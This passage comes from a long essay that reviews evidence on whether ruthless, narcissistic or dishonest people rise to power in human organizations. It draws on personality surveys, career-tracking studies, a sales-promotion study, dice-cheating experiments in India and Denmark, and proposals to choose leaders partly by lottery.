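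The gap between 3.9% and 0.2% is also hard to explain by promotion. If a company promotes one employee in ten, psychopaths can go from 0.2% of its staff to at most 2% of those promoted, and only if it promotes every one of them. If it promotes one in a hundred, psychopathy would have to correlate with promotion at about 0.5 to produce 3.9%, on the bell-curve assumptions used earlier. The survey correlations are far lower. So either these companies had hired unusually many psychopaths, or Babiak gave higher scores than the people who assessed the public would have given, or the sample was unrepresentative by chance.

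Babiak and colleagues also compared the same managers' psychopathy scores with their companies' appraisals, and this less famous result is more informative about how promotion works. Managers with more psychopathic traits got better ratings for charisma and presentation, including strategic thinking and communication, but worse ones for teamwork, management skills and accomplishments. A British Psychological Society digest adds that high scorers tended to hold higher positions, though it calls the evidence on psychopathy in business tentative. The findings depend on one man's scoring, but Tullock would have predicted something like them, since in his account bosses see how subordinates behave towards them but not what they achieve.

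WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study that applied Hare's psychopathy checklist to six chief executives involved in some of the largest fraud cases in history. All six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy.

### Who wants to lead

People with dark personality traits could also be common at the top because more of them apply for senior jobs. Du and colleagues tested this on 609 undergraduates at an American university. They split the dark triad into seven facets: boldness, meanness and disinhibition for psychopathy; cynical views and manipulative tactics for Machiavellianism; and desire for admiration and rivalry with others for narcissism. Two weeks later, the students filled in a questionnaire about which kinds of work interested them.

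Du and colleagues then used network analysis, which links two variables if they are still related after accounting for all the others, and added up the strength of each variable's links. Interest in "influence", meaning leading and persuading people in business, politics and law, had the highest total. It was also the main bridge between the personality facets and the job interests. A variable can have the highest total because it has many weak links, so this result doesn't show that any one link was strong.

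The separate facets fit the popular picture less well. According to Holistic News' *The Dark Side of Leadership Is No Accident*, cynical views and narcissism were linked to an interest in influence. But meanness, the closest of the seven facets to ruthlessness, was linked to an interest in technology and mechanical work. Students who favoured manipulative tactics leaned towards creative work and nature, and bolder students towards medicine and other health sciences. If these links hold up, the students most attracted to power are those who think badly of other people or want to be admired by them, rather than the callous ones.

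Students' interests are a weak guide to who will hold power in twenty years, and because the questionnaire combines politics with business and law, it can't identify future candidates for office. In a larger study, Lea de Hesselle, Ingo Zettler and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 people in Germany, the United States and Denmark, and used official registry data on the occupations of some of them. They measured a single "dark factor", the tendency to put one's own interests first, for example by cheating, aggression or manipulation. Scientific Frontline's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026) reports that people with high scores were less interested in social jobs such as nursing and teaching, and less likely to work in them. In Germany they were also more interested in "enterprising" jobs such as manager or salesperson, but in the United States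 and Denmark they generally weren't.

The country differences resemble those in the dice experiment that Klaas describes, where cheats were drawn to the civil service in India but not in Denmark. If selfish people avoid caring jobs such as nursing and teaching, they have to work somewhere else. That alone may make them a little more common in other occupations, including management, even if they have no special wish to be in charge.

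### Whether boldness belongs to psychopathy

The meaning of the psychopathy results depends on how psychopathy is defined, which researchers dispute. Many workplace studies divide it into boldness (social dominance and calm under pressure), meanness (lack of empathy) and disinhibition (impulsiveness). Neo, Sellbom and colleagues (2016), who studied 343 working adults, argued that research on psychopathy in companies had largely neglected boldness and had therefore revealed little about the possible benefits.

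Other psychologists doubt that boldness is part of psychopathy, for reasons set out in *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier*. Boldness correlates at only 0.06 to 0.39 with other measures of psychopathy. It has little or no relation to crime and violence, and it goes with happiness, self-esteem and good psychological adjustment. Subordinates also seem to appreciate it. In *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?*, subordinates who saw their managers as bold rated them less abusive, while those who saw their managers as mean or disinhibited rated them more abusive.

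The survey of 3,387 people helps show how much of the link between psychopathy and leadership reflects boldness, because it divides psychopathy into fearless dominance (which is close to boldness), impulsivity and coldheartedness. Their correlations with the number of leadership positions held were 0.15, 0.09 and 0.05. Because the three parts correlate at about 0.5 with one another, they need the same adjustment as narcissism and extraversion. Calculated from the published correlations, the figures for people who are alike on the other two parts are 0.16 for fearless dominance, 0.03 for impulsivity and −0.05 for coldheartedness. Among equally fearless and impulsive people, the colder ones had held slightly fewer leadership positions.

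These data show almost no sign that callousness helps people become leaders. Boldness does help, so someone who counts it as part of psychopathy can say that psychopathy helps, but boldness is the part that worries people least. As with narcissism, though, some callous people will still rise along with the bold ones.

### Measuring personality and rank at the same time

Another problem is that most of the surveys measure personality after people already have their jobs, and a job can change the answers. A bigger sample would not solve this. One statement on the most widely used narcissism questionnaire is "I have a natural talent for influencing people". A manager with forty subordinates has more reason to agree than a clerk whom nobody listens to, even if the two were equally vain when they started. Some of the correlation between narcissism and rank may therefore arise because the questions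 partly measure rank.

Executives rarely fill in research questionnaires, so some researchers infer narcissism from public records, such as the prominence of the chief executive's photograph in the annual report, or his pay divided by that of the second-highest-paid executive. The pay ratio is especially doubtful for studying power, because a chief executive who controls his board can probably get a bigger salary whether or not he is narcissistic. Grijalva and colleagues worried that researchers who devise both the narcissism measure and the performance measure may unintentionally favour the result they expect, but in their data these studies gave about the same result as studies that used questionnaires.

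A survey of current leaders also leaves out people who lost their posts. It will understate how often ruthless people get promoted if companies fire many ruthless managers after a few years, and overstate it if victims resign and the bully stays, which Medical Xpress describes as common. Anderson and colleagues measured personality first, so their null result for disagreeable people avoids most of these problems.

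## Studies that follow careers over years

A personality score taken before someone's first promotion can't be a result of that promotion. Studies that start with such scores can therefore separate the effect of personality on promotion from the effect of promotion on personality, which surveys of people already in their posts can't do. This matters because personality is still changing when careers begin. In *Personality and career advancement*, Wille (2012) cites evidence that most adult personality change happens between 20 and 40, and that experiences at work contribute to it. Most people also win their first promotions in those years.

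Even when personality is measured early, the data can't show whether outgoing students become managers because bosses prefer outgoing people, because the students choose careers with more management posts, or because they apply for promotion more often.

### Two studies of American graduates

Anderson and colleagues ran two studies, one of 457 people and one of another 214. The participants had filled in personality questionnaires for extra course credit as undergraduates or MBA students at American universities. In 2018, about 14 years later on average, the researchers traced them and asked about their jobs. The researchers had registered their analysis plans in advance, so they could not try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

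The researchers measured power in three ways and averaged the results. Participants rated their influence over important decisions and their control over subordinates, such as their ability to punish or reward them. They also reported their level in the hierarchy, which the researchers divided by the number of levels in the organization. In the second study, two to four coworkers also rated each participant's influence. The coworkers' ratings agreed fairly closely with the participants' own, and participants did not overrate themselves on average.

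The table gives the difference in power, in standard deviations, between people who were one standard deviation apart on one trait as students but alike on the other. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Trait as a student | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeableness | 0.045 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.020 (−0.12 to 0.15) |
| Extraversion | 0.252 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.240 (0.11 to 0.37) |

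Extraverted students had clearly gained more power, but disagreeable students had not. Moderately disagreeable people did no better than very agreeable or very disagreeable ones. The result for disagreeableness was much the same for men and women, in large and small organizations, and for people who changed jobs often or rarely.

Anderson and colleagues measured personality again in 2018, and disagreeableness didn't predict power then either. They suggest that having power may be what makes powerful people behave nastily. But if power had made these graduates noticeably nastier, the powerful ones should have been more disagreeable than the others by 2018, unless their organizations had also been holding disagreeable people back. The simpler reading is that, at the ranks these people had reached, neither the choice of whom to promote nor the experience of holding power made the powerful group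 much more or less disagreeable than the rest.

Surveys find small positive correlations between leadership and both narcissism and psychopathy, while these studies found none for disagreeableness. Timing can't be the whole reason, because the second measurement assessed personality and power at the same time and still showed no correlation. The choice of trait may matter more, since narcissism overlaps heavily with extraversion and the figures in the table compare people who are equally extraverted.

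### How large an advantage the studies could have missed

Anderson and colleagues write that "Nasty individuals reach the top just as often as nice individuals," but this claim is stronger than their data support. The average of the two estimates for disagreeableness, weighted by precision, is 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. That interval includes 0.07, the weak correlation used earlier in the promotion arithmetic, and its upper end is close to the 0.12 that surveys found for narcissism. A rough correction for measurement error in the questionnaires raises the upper end to about 0.15.

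Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, and before any correction for error, an interval from −0.04 to 0.11 means that 1.7% to 5% of the top one in a thousand would be very disagreeable, compared with 2.3% of everyone. Very disagreeable people could therefore be about twice as common at the very top as elsewhere, or slightly rarer. The studies do make it unlikely that disagreeableness helps as much as extraversion, since a coefficient of 0.25 means that about 12% of the top one in a thousand would be very extraverted.

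The result for combative workplaces is even less certain, and it matters more for Christiano's claim, which predicts that influence-seekers do best where nobody keeps them in check. Participants rated how harsh, selfish, suspicious and political their organization was. The researchers tested whether disagreeableness was more useful in the harsher organizations and found no statistically significant difference. It did appear more useful there in the first study, where each additional standard deviation of combativeness raised the coefficient for disagreeableness by an estimated 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.16. If that estimate is right, the coefficient would be about 0.12 in a workplace one standard deviation more combative than average, and about −0.02 in a workplace one standard deviation less combative. The second study's estimate was 0.03, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.18.

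Few of these workplaces were very combative. The average rating was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a workplace one standard deviation harsher scored 4.2, just above the midpoint. The studies therefore provide little evidence about organizations where almost everyone behaves badly. A British Psychological Society digest makes a similar point, that disagreeable people may be more likely to rise in industries where kindness is neither valued nor very useful.

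### Why aggression did not pay

Disagreeable people may have failed to gain power either because bullying doesn't work or because something else about them cancels out its benefit. To find out which, Anderson and colleagues asked participants in the second study and their coworkers about four kinds of behaviour: intimidating others, building alliances with influential people, caring about colleagues and doing the job well.

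| Behaviour at work | Correlation with power | Correlation with extraversion as a student | Correlation with disagreeableness as a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Political | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Generous | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Competent | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

All four kinds of behaviour were associated with having more power, and extraverts did more of all four. Disagreeable people intimidated others more but helped them less. The researchers calculated that someone one standard deviation more disagreeable gained 0.11 standard deviations of power through aggression but lost 0.16 through lack of generosity, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

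Aggression looks more useful in this calculation than in the plain correlation of 0.21, because aggressive people tended to be less generous. The published figures imply that, among equally generous people, an extra standard deviation of aggression went with about half a standard deviation more power. Someone who could frighten rivals while staying helpful to everyone else might therefore do very well, though most disagreeable people apparently don't manage this.

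The table also helps separate scheming from nastiness. Power was most closely associated with political behaviour, which many people think of as scheming, but disagreeable people did no more of it than others. Political behaviour can be honest, however, and coworkers may not notice when an ally is using them, so a charming manipulator could score high on political behaviour and even on generosity.

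This part of the study loses the main advantage of measuring personality first, because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time. A manager may feel free to intimidate people because she already has power. The same raters also judged both, which can exaggerate the links between them. Participants supplied their raters' email addresses, and a bully would probably leave out his victims.

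### Who is missing from these studies

In the first study, the researchers emailed 1,558 people, and 506 (32.5%) responded. Those who responded had similar personalities to those who didn't, but the researchers couldn't compare the two groups' careers. The study would overstate disagreeable people's success if those whose careers had gone badly were especially likely to ignore the email, and understate it if those with a lot of power were too busy to respond.

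Participants were about 38 years old on average, so few could have reached the top of a large organization. A random sample of 671 workers would, on average, include fewer than one person from the top 0.1 percent. Rank was scored as a person's level divided by the number of levels in the organization, so the head of a small firm would score the same as the head of a huge one. The first study left out the self-employed and anyone in an organization with fewer than five employees, so it missed people who avoid having a boss at all.

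All the participants had studied at selective American universities. Anderson and colleagues worry that this may have hidden some of the effect of competence, since nearly everyone in the sample was capable. It may also have hidden some of the effect of disagreeableness, if the most aggressive teenagers never got into such universities. In Medical Xpress (2020), Anderson said the findings don't directly cover electoral politics, but he expected some parallels because politicians also need allies, and toxic behaviour makes allies hard to keep.

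### Dark traits among Flemish graduates

A Belgian project started with a broader group of students, including philosophers, lawyers, economists and engineers, according to Wille. In the spring of 1994, three months before graduation, 934 students at the University of Ghent and an industrial engineering school completed detailed personality questionnaires. A year later, 612 of them responded to a follow-up, so the project had already lost about a third of its sample.

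Wille, De Fruyt and De Clercq (2013), in *Expanding and reconceptualizing aberrant personality at work*, used this project to study careers up to 2009. They combined scores on the Big Five traits into profiles that resemble personality disorders. Students have less reason to lie about their sociability or temper than about whether they manipulate others. But a profile built from ordinary traits may miss something specific to manipulation.

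Adding the profiles to ordinary personality scores improved predictions of career success. This doesn't show that dark traits helped people succeed, since a profile that reliably held people back would also improve the predictions. Career success is also broader than power, as it can include income and job satisfaction.

Wille and colleagues also raised the possibility of a "dark optimum", meaning that some jobs may suit people with a moderate amount of a dark trait better than people with very little or a lot. Anderson and colleagues tested the same idea for disagreeableness. The results of their first study slightly favored it but were not statistically significant, and their second study found almost no sign of it.

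### Ambition over a career

The long-term evidence is more favourable to ambition. In 1982 David McClelland and Richard Boyatzis published a study of managers at AT&T, the American telephone company, who had written short stories about pictures early in their careers. Psychologists scored the stories for a need for power and a need for friendship. They also counted how often the word "not" appeared, which they treated as a sign of self-restraint. Managers with at least a moderate need for power, a lower need for friendship and high self-restraint tended to have risen further after 8 and 16 years. This held only for managers in non-technical jobs, and the pattern had no clear link with promotion among those with engineering responsibilities.

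McClelland's "need for power" is milder than the worrying trait it sounds like. Batista (2006), in *McClelland and Burnham on Power and Management*, quotes a definition that excludes dictatorial behaviour and describes "a desire to have impact, to be strong and influential", which by itself is ambition. The successful managers at AT&T also showed restraint, which a bully presumably lacks. Their low need for friendship is harder to interpret, because it could describe a callous manager or a fair one who refuses favours to friends.

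A 2012 study of ambition by Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller covered a longer period, using records of 717 highly intelligent Americans whom psychologists had followed for seven decades. The more ambitious ones got more education, more prestigious jobs and higher incomes. Extraverted and conscientious people tended to be more ambitious, which may explain part of extraverts' advantage in Anderson and colleagues' studies. However, none of these outcomes measures power, and a group chosen for high intelligence is even less typical than the graduates of selective universities.

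People who want influence seem to get more of it, at least in some careers. We can infer little about ruthlessness from this, though ambition and dishonesty can overlap. In surveys, people whose ambitions centre on external rewards are more willing to misrepresent their qualifications when applying for jobs.

### Promoting the best salespeople

A company can end up with bad managers even if none of them schemed to get the job. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested this with records from 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011 in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*. The firms used the same software to track sales and calculate pay, so the researchers could see what each of 38,843 sales workers had sold. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to management.

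In their satirical 1969 book *The Peter Principle*, Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull claimed that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. Benson and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that firms promote the people who do best in their current jobs even when others would make better managers.

Selling more clearly helped people get promoted. A worker who sold twice as much as a comparable colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Having the highest sales on the team also added about 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance of promotion, which averaged only 0.23%. This is what one would expect if promotion is a contest of the kind Lazear and Rosen described.

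To measure how good the new managers were, Benson and colleagues looked at what happened to their subordinates' sales. Simply comparing teams would have been unfair, because some managers inherit excellent salespeople. The researchers used workers who had served under more than one manager, and estimated

$$\text{Sales}_{imft} = a + \delta_i + \delta_m + \delta_{f \times t} + X_{it} + \varepsilon_{imft}$$

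The left side is the logarithm of what worker $i$ sold under manager $m$ at firm $f$ in month $t$. The term $\delta_i$ accounts for how much that worker usually sells, $\delta_{f \times t}$ accounts for good and bad months for the whole firm, and $X_{it}$ adjusts for experience. The remainder, apart from a constant and chance, is $\delta_m$, the manager's own contribution. A manager scores well if people sell more under her than under other managers.

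The best salespeople made worse managers. When one new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, the higher seller's subordinates each sold 6.1% less on average.

By itself this doesn't show that the firms were favouring sellers over better managers. A firm might have promoted a few weak sellers because it saw they had a rare talent for management, while the weak sellers it passed over would have managed badly. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at workers who were promoted when their firm was promoting many people, but who would have been passed over in a quieter month. If firms cared only about management ability, these borderline workers should have made equally good managers whether they had sold a lot or a little. But the stronger sellers among them made worse managers, so firms had been holding strong sellers to a lower standard.

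Benson and colleagues estimate that a policy aimed only at finding good managers would have raised the average quality of new managers by 30%, measured by their effect on subordinates' sales. The firms could have looked at how many colleagues a worker shared sales with. Workers who had collaborated more tended to become better managers, but collaboration did not consistently help them get promoted.

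This is a real case of Price's prospector, who collects silver because he is looking for gold. The firms rewarded a property they could easily see and got poor managers along with it. The result also limits Tullock's explanation for bad bosses, which relies on work being hard to measure, because these firms could measure sales to the dollar and still often promoted the wrong people.

The data don't support the idea that such a policy helps ambitious, selfish workers into management, such as the "lone wolves" in sales who guard their leads and avoid sharing clients. Sales and collaboration had a positive correlation of 0.19, so high sellers tended to share credit with slightly more colleagues. However, the records contain no personality scores, and sharing credit for a sale is only a rough sign of generosity.

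In *Power is the great motivator* (2003), McClelland gives a more ordinary explanation for why good sellers can manage badly. He argues that people with a strong need for achievement want to do things themselves and see quick results, which suits selling, but a manager has to let other people do the work. If he is right, the poor managers in these firms may have had too little desire for influence over others, rather than too much.

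The firms may also have had good reasons to promote on sales. Doing so gives workers the incentive that Lazear and Rosen described and leaves less room for favouritism. Firms gave sales less weight when the new manager would lead a large team, where a bad choice does more harm, and when they already paid generously for sales. *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2025), which simulates promotions on a computer, suggests that firms could keep promoting on merit but train people for their new jobs, or demote those who did better at a lower level.

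Promoting people for collaboration instead might not work for long. Benson and colleagues point out that workers could then add coworkers' names to sales they had made alone. Collaboration may predict good management partly because workers have had little reason to fake it so far.

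## Experiments on who takes power and how leaders are chosen

In the career studies, the participants picked their own jobs and their bosses decided whom to promote, so the researchers could only observe. In a laboratory, researchers can pick a leader by lot, give one leader more power than another, or offer hundreds of people the same chance to cheat. But these experiments are less realistic, since laboratory power is usually worth a few dollars and doesn't last long.

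### Dishonest students and government jobs

The dice results that Klaas describes in *Corruptible* come from two separate studies. The Indian study, Hanna and Wang's *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), recruited 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private, wrote down the results and received half a rupee per point. Nobody checked the rolls, so students could report whatever they liked.

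An honest student would score 147 points on average, and about one honest student in 100 would reach 173 by luck. If all 669 students had been honest, about seven would have reached 173, but about 229 did. Most of those 229 must have cheated, although a high score alone can't prove that any particular student did.

In Hanna and Wang's 2014 draft, students with totals above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. A one-standard-deviation increase in the total was associated with a 4.2-point increase, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity were also more interested in government work.

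To test whether cheating for a few rupees is related to corruption, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses. Researchers had visited the nurses' clinics unannounced over two years. Nurses with totals above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent from work while being paid. A nurse's total had no relation to whether the doctor at the same clinic turned up, so the result doesn't just reflect badly run clinics.

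Direct questions worked less well. The nurses' opinions about bribery and promotion did not predict their absences, and students who admitted paying a fixer to arrange bribes did not report higher dice totals than other students. This supports the worry that dishonest people also give misleading answers to questionnaires. However, students who were more agreeable or more neurotic (emotionally unstable) reported lower totals.

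The Danish study used a guessing game. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, asked 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen to think of a number from 1 to 6. A die then appeared on the screen, and the students reported which number they had thought of, winning about 33 cents if it matched. They did this 40 times. If a student reports $Y$ correct guesses, the estimated share of rounds in which he cheated is

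$$\hat\theta = \frac{6}{5}\left(\frac{Y}{40} - \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

For example, a student with 20 correct guesses has an estimated cheat rate of 40%. He would have cheated in 16 rounds and guessed correctly by chance in four of the other 24, at the expected rate of one in six.

On average, the students cheated in 42% of rounds. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14% to 17% hardly ever cheated, while 17% to 23% cheated almost every time. Students who ranked public administration in their top two of eight careers cheated in 36% of rounds, compared with 46% for the others. The correlation between cheating and wanting such a job was about −0.13, so the Danish effect was about as weak as the Indian one, but in the opposite direction.

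### Why the pattern reversed

Hanna and Wang's model of who applies to the civil service shows how one rule could produce both results. Leaving aside the cost of studying for the entrance exam, a person applies if

$$k + g(P, C) > f(A)$$

On the left, $k$ is the government wage and $g$ is everything else the person gets from the job, which rises with public spirit, $P$, and willingness to cheat, $C$. The right side is the wage someone of ability $A$ could earn in a private company. A high $C$ makes the job more attractive where officials can easily take bribes or skip work. Where they can't, $C$ adds little, and a low wage puts off everyone except those who like the work.

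The model also implies that an entrance exam that picks the cleverest applicants might pick the most corrupt. Able people can earn more elsewhere, so those who still apply should be either unusually public-spirited or unusually corrupt. The Bangalore students did not show this pattern, since cheating predicted an interest in government work about equally well among the more and the less able.

Barfort and colleagues found that money explained part of the Danish pattern. Starting salaries for these graduates are about 5,000 kroner (833 dollars) a month higher in private jobs, and the students who cheated most were especially drawn to finance, which pays best. Students who cared more about wages cheated more and were less interested in public administration. The opposite was true of students who gave more to charity. Among students who cared equally about wages and gave equally to charity,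 the gap in cheating between those more and less interested in public administration was 30% smaller.

Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between a public and a private job at nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who chose the public job cheated in 31% of rounds, and those who chose the private one cheated in 43%. The difference shrank as public pay rose, and it reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. So raising officials' salaries, which is often recommended to stop corruption, could attract less honest applicants. But higher pay also gives officials more to lose if they are caught, and the researchers don't recommend that corrupt countries cut salaries.

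These results are evidence against any general rule that government attracts dishonest people. They can't show which feature of a country determines whether honest or dishonest people want to work there, because India and Denmark differ in pay, corruption, job security and much else, and Barfort and colleagues could not vary how corrupt the students believed the public sector to be. The students also differed, since most of the Indians were studying commerce, while the Danes were studying the subjects the Danish civil service recruits from.

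If corruption itself determines who applies to the civil service, hiring could reinforce the level of corruption a country already has. A clean civil service would keep attracting honest applicants and a corrupt one dishonest applicants, even if bosses in both ignored honesty when promoting people.

### What people give up for the right to decide

A student who cheats at dice may want a government job for the money and have no interest in power. To find out whether people want power for its own sake, economists try to remove every other reason for wanting it.

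Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people give up to make a decision themselves. A participant could make a choice that affected both her own and another player's earnings, or let the other player make it. The researchers found the point at which she didn't mind which of them decided. Later they asked her to value the possible winnings from each option as a gamble, with no decision attached. If she valued the winnings from delegating at 11 and those from deciding herself at 10, the right to decide must have been worth 1 to her, because she had been indifferent between the two options. Most participants placed a positive value on the right to decide.

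However, people may pay to keep a decision for reasons other than enjoying power, such as wanting freedom to choose or disliking interference in their affairs. *Decision Rights*, by Neri and Rommeswinkel, reports an experiment designed to separate these motives. Dislike of interference best explained most participants' behaviour. An official who guards his department's independence may therefore be motivated by dislike of interference rather than desire for power.

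Other experiments do find that some people like having power over others. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman found that a substantial fraction of participants accepted lower pay to decide what someone else would earn, even though they gained nothing else from it. They valued this power more when they determined the other person's outcome directly, and how much discretion they had also mattered.

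In *Who Wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz tested samples of the general population in six countries. Participants divided money between two strangers and kept none of it. The researchers first found divisions that a participant considered equally good, then asked how much she would pay to choose among them herself instead of letting someone else choose. Participants had no material reason to pay, but some did, and the amounts varied a good deal.

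If such people also apply for senior posts more often, organizations will have more of them at the top, and could pay them less, even if no one favours them. The experiments do not show that they are ruthless. In another experiment, economists let players buy and sell the role of deciding how to split some money. Players who held the role tended to ask more for it than others would pay, and this reluctance to give it up appeared among the more generous players. Some people may hold on to power because they think they will use it better than others would.

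### Leaders who look effective

Promotion depends on how candidates appear to the people who judge them. In 2011, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam tested how far impressions of a narcissistic leader could differ from the leader's results. They put 150 students into 50 groups of three and drew each group's leader at random, so the groups could not have picked narcissists for other qualities. They measured the leaders' narcissism with a 40-item questionnaire.

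Each group of students had to choose the best of three applicants for a job as a secret agent. Every applicant had 15 traits, such as being able to fly an F-16, but each student saw only nine of them. The psychologists divided the information so that the best applicant, A, would look mediocre unless the students told each other what they knew.

| Applicant | Good and bad traits each student saw | Good and bad traits the group had in total |
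|---|---|---|
| A | 3 good, 3 bad | 9 good, 3 bad |
| B | 6 good, 2 bad | 6 good, 6 bad |
| C | 4 good, 3 bad | 6 good, 3 bad |

Group members rated narcissistic leaders as more effective, with a correlation of 0.39, mainly because such leaders seemed to have more authority. But their groups shared less of the information that only one member had (−0.32), and they chose A less often. Members with narcissistic leaders also rated the exchange of information as worse, but they apparently didn't blame the leader for it.

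This is the clearest laboratory case of a selector being misled, much as Tullock thought bosses are. But nobody voted for these leaders or decided whether to keep them, so it is not quite promotion by peers. The surveys described earlier link narcissism with being picked as a leader, but they also suggest that the link weakens as people get to know each other, and these students were strangers.

With only 50 groups, the correlation of −0.32 could plausibly be anywhere from −0.55 to −0.05. The task also depended entirely on pooling information, which narcissists may be particularly bad at. The psychologists suggest that narcissistic leaders might help a group that is short of time, because narcissists tend to perform better under pressure. Grijalva and colleagues found that, across many kinds of work, narcissism has almost no correlation with how well a leader does.

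### Power assigned at random

Surveys have trouble separating the effects of holding office from differences in who gets it. Experiments can separate the two by assigning power at random. The powerful and the powerless are then alike on average at the start, so the covariance term in Price's equation is zero apart from chance, and any later difference must come from the power itself.

In a 2015 experiment by Samuel Bendahan and colleagues, leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive, and could take more for themselves at a cost to the group as a whole. The researchers randomly varied how many followers and options each leader had. Leaders with more power took more for themselves. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

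It is harder to say whether power changed these people or only let them do what they were already willing to do. A leader with more followers has more to take, and one with more options may find one that suits him better. A good enough test could in principle have screened out leaders who were already willing, but no test before their appointment would have caught greed that developed once they had power. The result for honesty suggests that at least one obvious test would not have been enough.

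The difference matters less to an organization that has already appointed him. Limits on what a leader can take should help either way, because they reduce both the temptation and any change it causes.

Outside the laboratory, the Indian nurses who had spent longer in government service reported higher dice totals, which hints that the job may make people less honest. But the same pattern would appear if honest nurses tended to resign, or if the government had recruited less honest people in earlier years. Nurses who had stayed longer at the same clinic reported lower totals. Hanna and Wang suggest that corrupt nurses may be better at getting transferred to good postings, or that clinics keep honest ones.

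### Choosing leaders partly by lot

If competition favors the wrong people, an organization could choose its leaders partly by lottery. In 2020, Joël Berger and colleagues compared leaders chosen by competition, by lottery, and by a mixture of the two. Overconfident leaders claimed less for themselves when the choice had been partly random. This may be because winning a contest convinces overconfident people that they deserve more than the others, while those who know they were also lucky in the draw have less reason to think so.

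Choosing leaders partly at random also reduces the advantage that bold candidates get from gambling. In the earlier example, 100 bold candidates and 900 cautious ones competed for ten posts, and the bold ones took about eight. If the organization instead shortlisted the best 100 results and drew ten names at random, the bold candidates would make up about a quarter of the shortlist and take two or three posts. A lottery makes scheming less worthwhile too, since a faction that gets its candidate onto the shortlist still can't be sure that candidate will get a post.

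The main objection to a lottery is that it removes selection for good qualities along with selection for bad ones. Suppose an organization promotes one candidate in ten, using a score that correlates at 0.07 with callousness and at 0.5 (an invented figure) with ability. The earlier arithmetic shows how far the promoted candidates' average on each trait exceeds the average for all candidates, in standard deviations.

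| How the organization chooses | Rise in callousness | Rise in ability |
|---|---|---|
| The top 10% advance | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Lottery among the top 30% | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Lottery among everyone | 0 | 0 |

Drawing lots among the top 30% cuts the rises in callousness and ability by a third. The average leader is then 0.04 standard deviations less callous but 0.30 less able, which is worthwhile only if callous leaders do far more damage than incompetent ones. The tradeoff improves if the score is a poor guide to ability. In the sales firms that Benson and colleagues studied, the best sellers tended to make worse managers, so drawing lots among competent sellers might have produced better managers.

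Those firms would have lost sales as a result, however. If a place on a shortlist brings only a one-in-three chance of promotion, it is worth about a third as much as promotion itself, and workers have less reason to compete for it. In Lazear and Rosen's terms, the firm would need a bigger pay gap to get the same effort. A leader chosen by lot may also have a harder time persuading people to follow him. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices by lot but elected its generals, presumably because a bad general could lose a war.

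A lottery among volunteers also doesn't change who volunteers. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 recruits were ruthless, drawing ten names at random would still put about six ruthless people in senior posts. To change that, an organization would have to draw from everyone who could do the job, as courts do with jurors, and accept that some of the people it picks will not want the job.

### Small stakes, short groups and student samples

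None of these participants had anything like the power of a minister. The most an Indian student could earn from the dice was 126 rupees, a little under three dollars, and the Danish survey took a typical student 25 minutes and paid about 13 dollars on average. Whether people cheat for a few cents may not predict whether they would take a bribe in office, where the sums are larger and getting caught could mean prison. Barfort and colleagues varied the payments in pilot studies and saw no effect on cheating, but they tested only amounts that a university survey can afford.

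Short duration is a bigger problem for the studies of leaders. Members of a laboratory group don't need each other's help next month, so a leader who takes too much loses no allies. Anderson and colleagues found that disagreeable people lost about as much power through their lack of generosity as they gained through aggression, and that loss presumably builds up slowly. Brief experiments with strangers will therefore tend to overstate how much selfish behaviour helps people in a real office.

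Students are a reasonable sample for studying who enters a career, since they are about to choose one, but they are a weaker guide to how people behave once in it. The nurses, for example, cheated much less than the students. About 9% of the nurses reached 173 points, compared with 34% of the students. However, the nurses played at work, and they played for sweets because the government would not allow cash payments, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether civil servants are more honest than students.

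Other researchers have tested the Indian result with different tasks. Barfort and colleagues cite a corruption experiment at two Indian universities, which found more dishonesty at the one that prepares students for public service. They also cite a study of Indonesian students that found no link between taking part in bribery in a game and wanting a government job. That study had only 60 students, according to Hanna and Wang, and the game was openly about corruption, which may have made the students more cautious. In a second game that Hanna and Wang ran themselves, students could lie to one another for money, and lying did not predict who wanted a government job either.

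The Danish researchers also checked some of their students' later careers. By the end of 2017, 155 of them had graduated and started work. The gap in cheating between those in public and private jobs was almost the same as the gap the survey had found between students who preferred each kind of job, but it was not statistically significant. With so few people, the margin of error on a gap of ten percentage points is roughly 12 points either way.

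## Case histories and large-sample tests of the iron law of oligarchy

The career studies and experiments test whether the people who gain power are unusual. Robert Michels, a German sociologist, thought a small leadership would take lasting control of any large organization, even one whose members chose decent, committed leaders. If he was right, an organization can end up serving its leaders without ever having favoured ruthless candidates.

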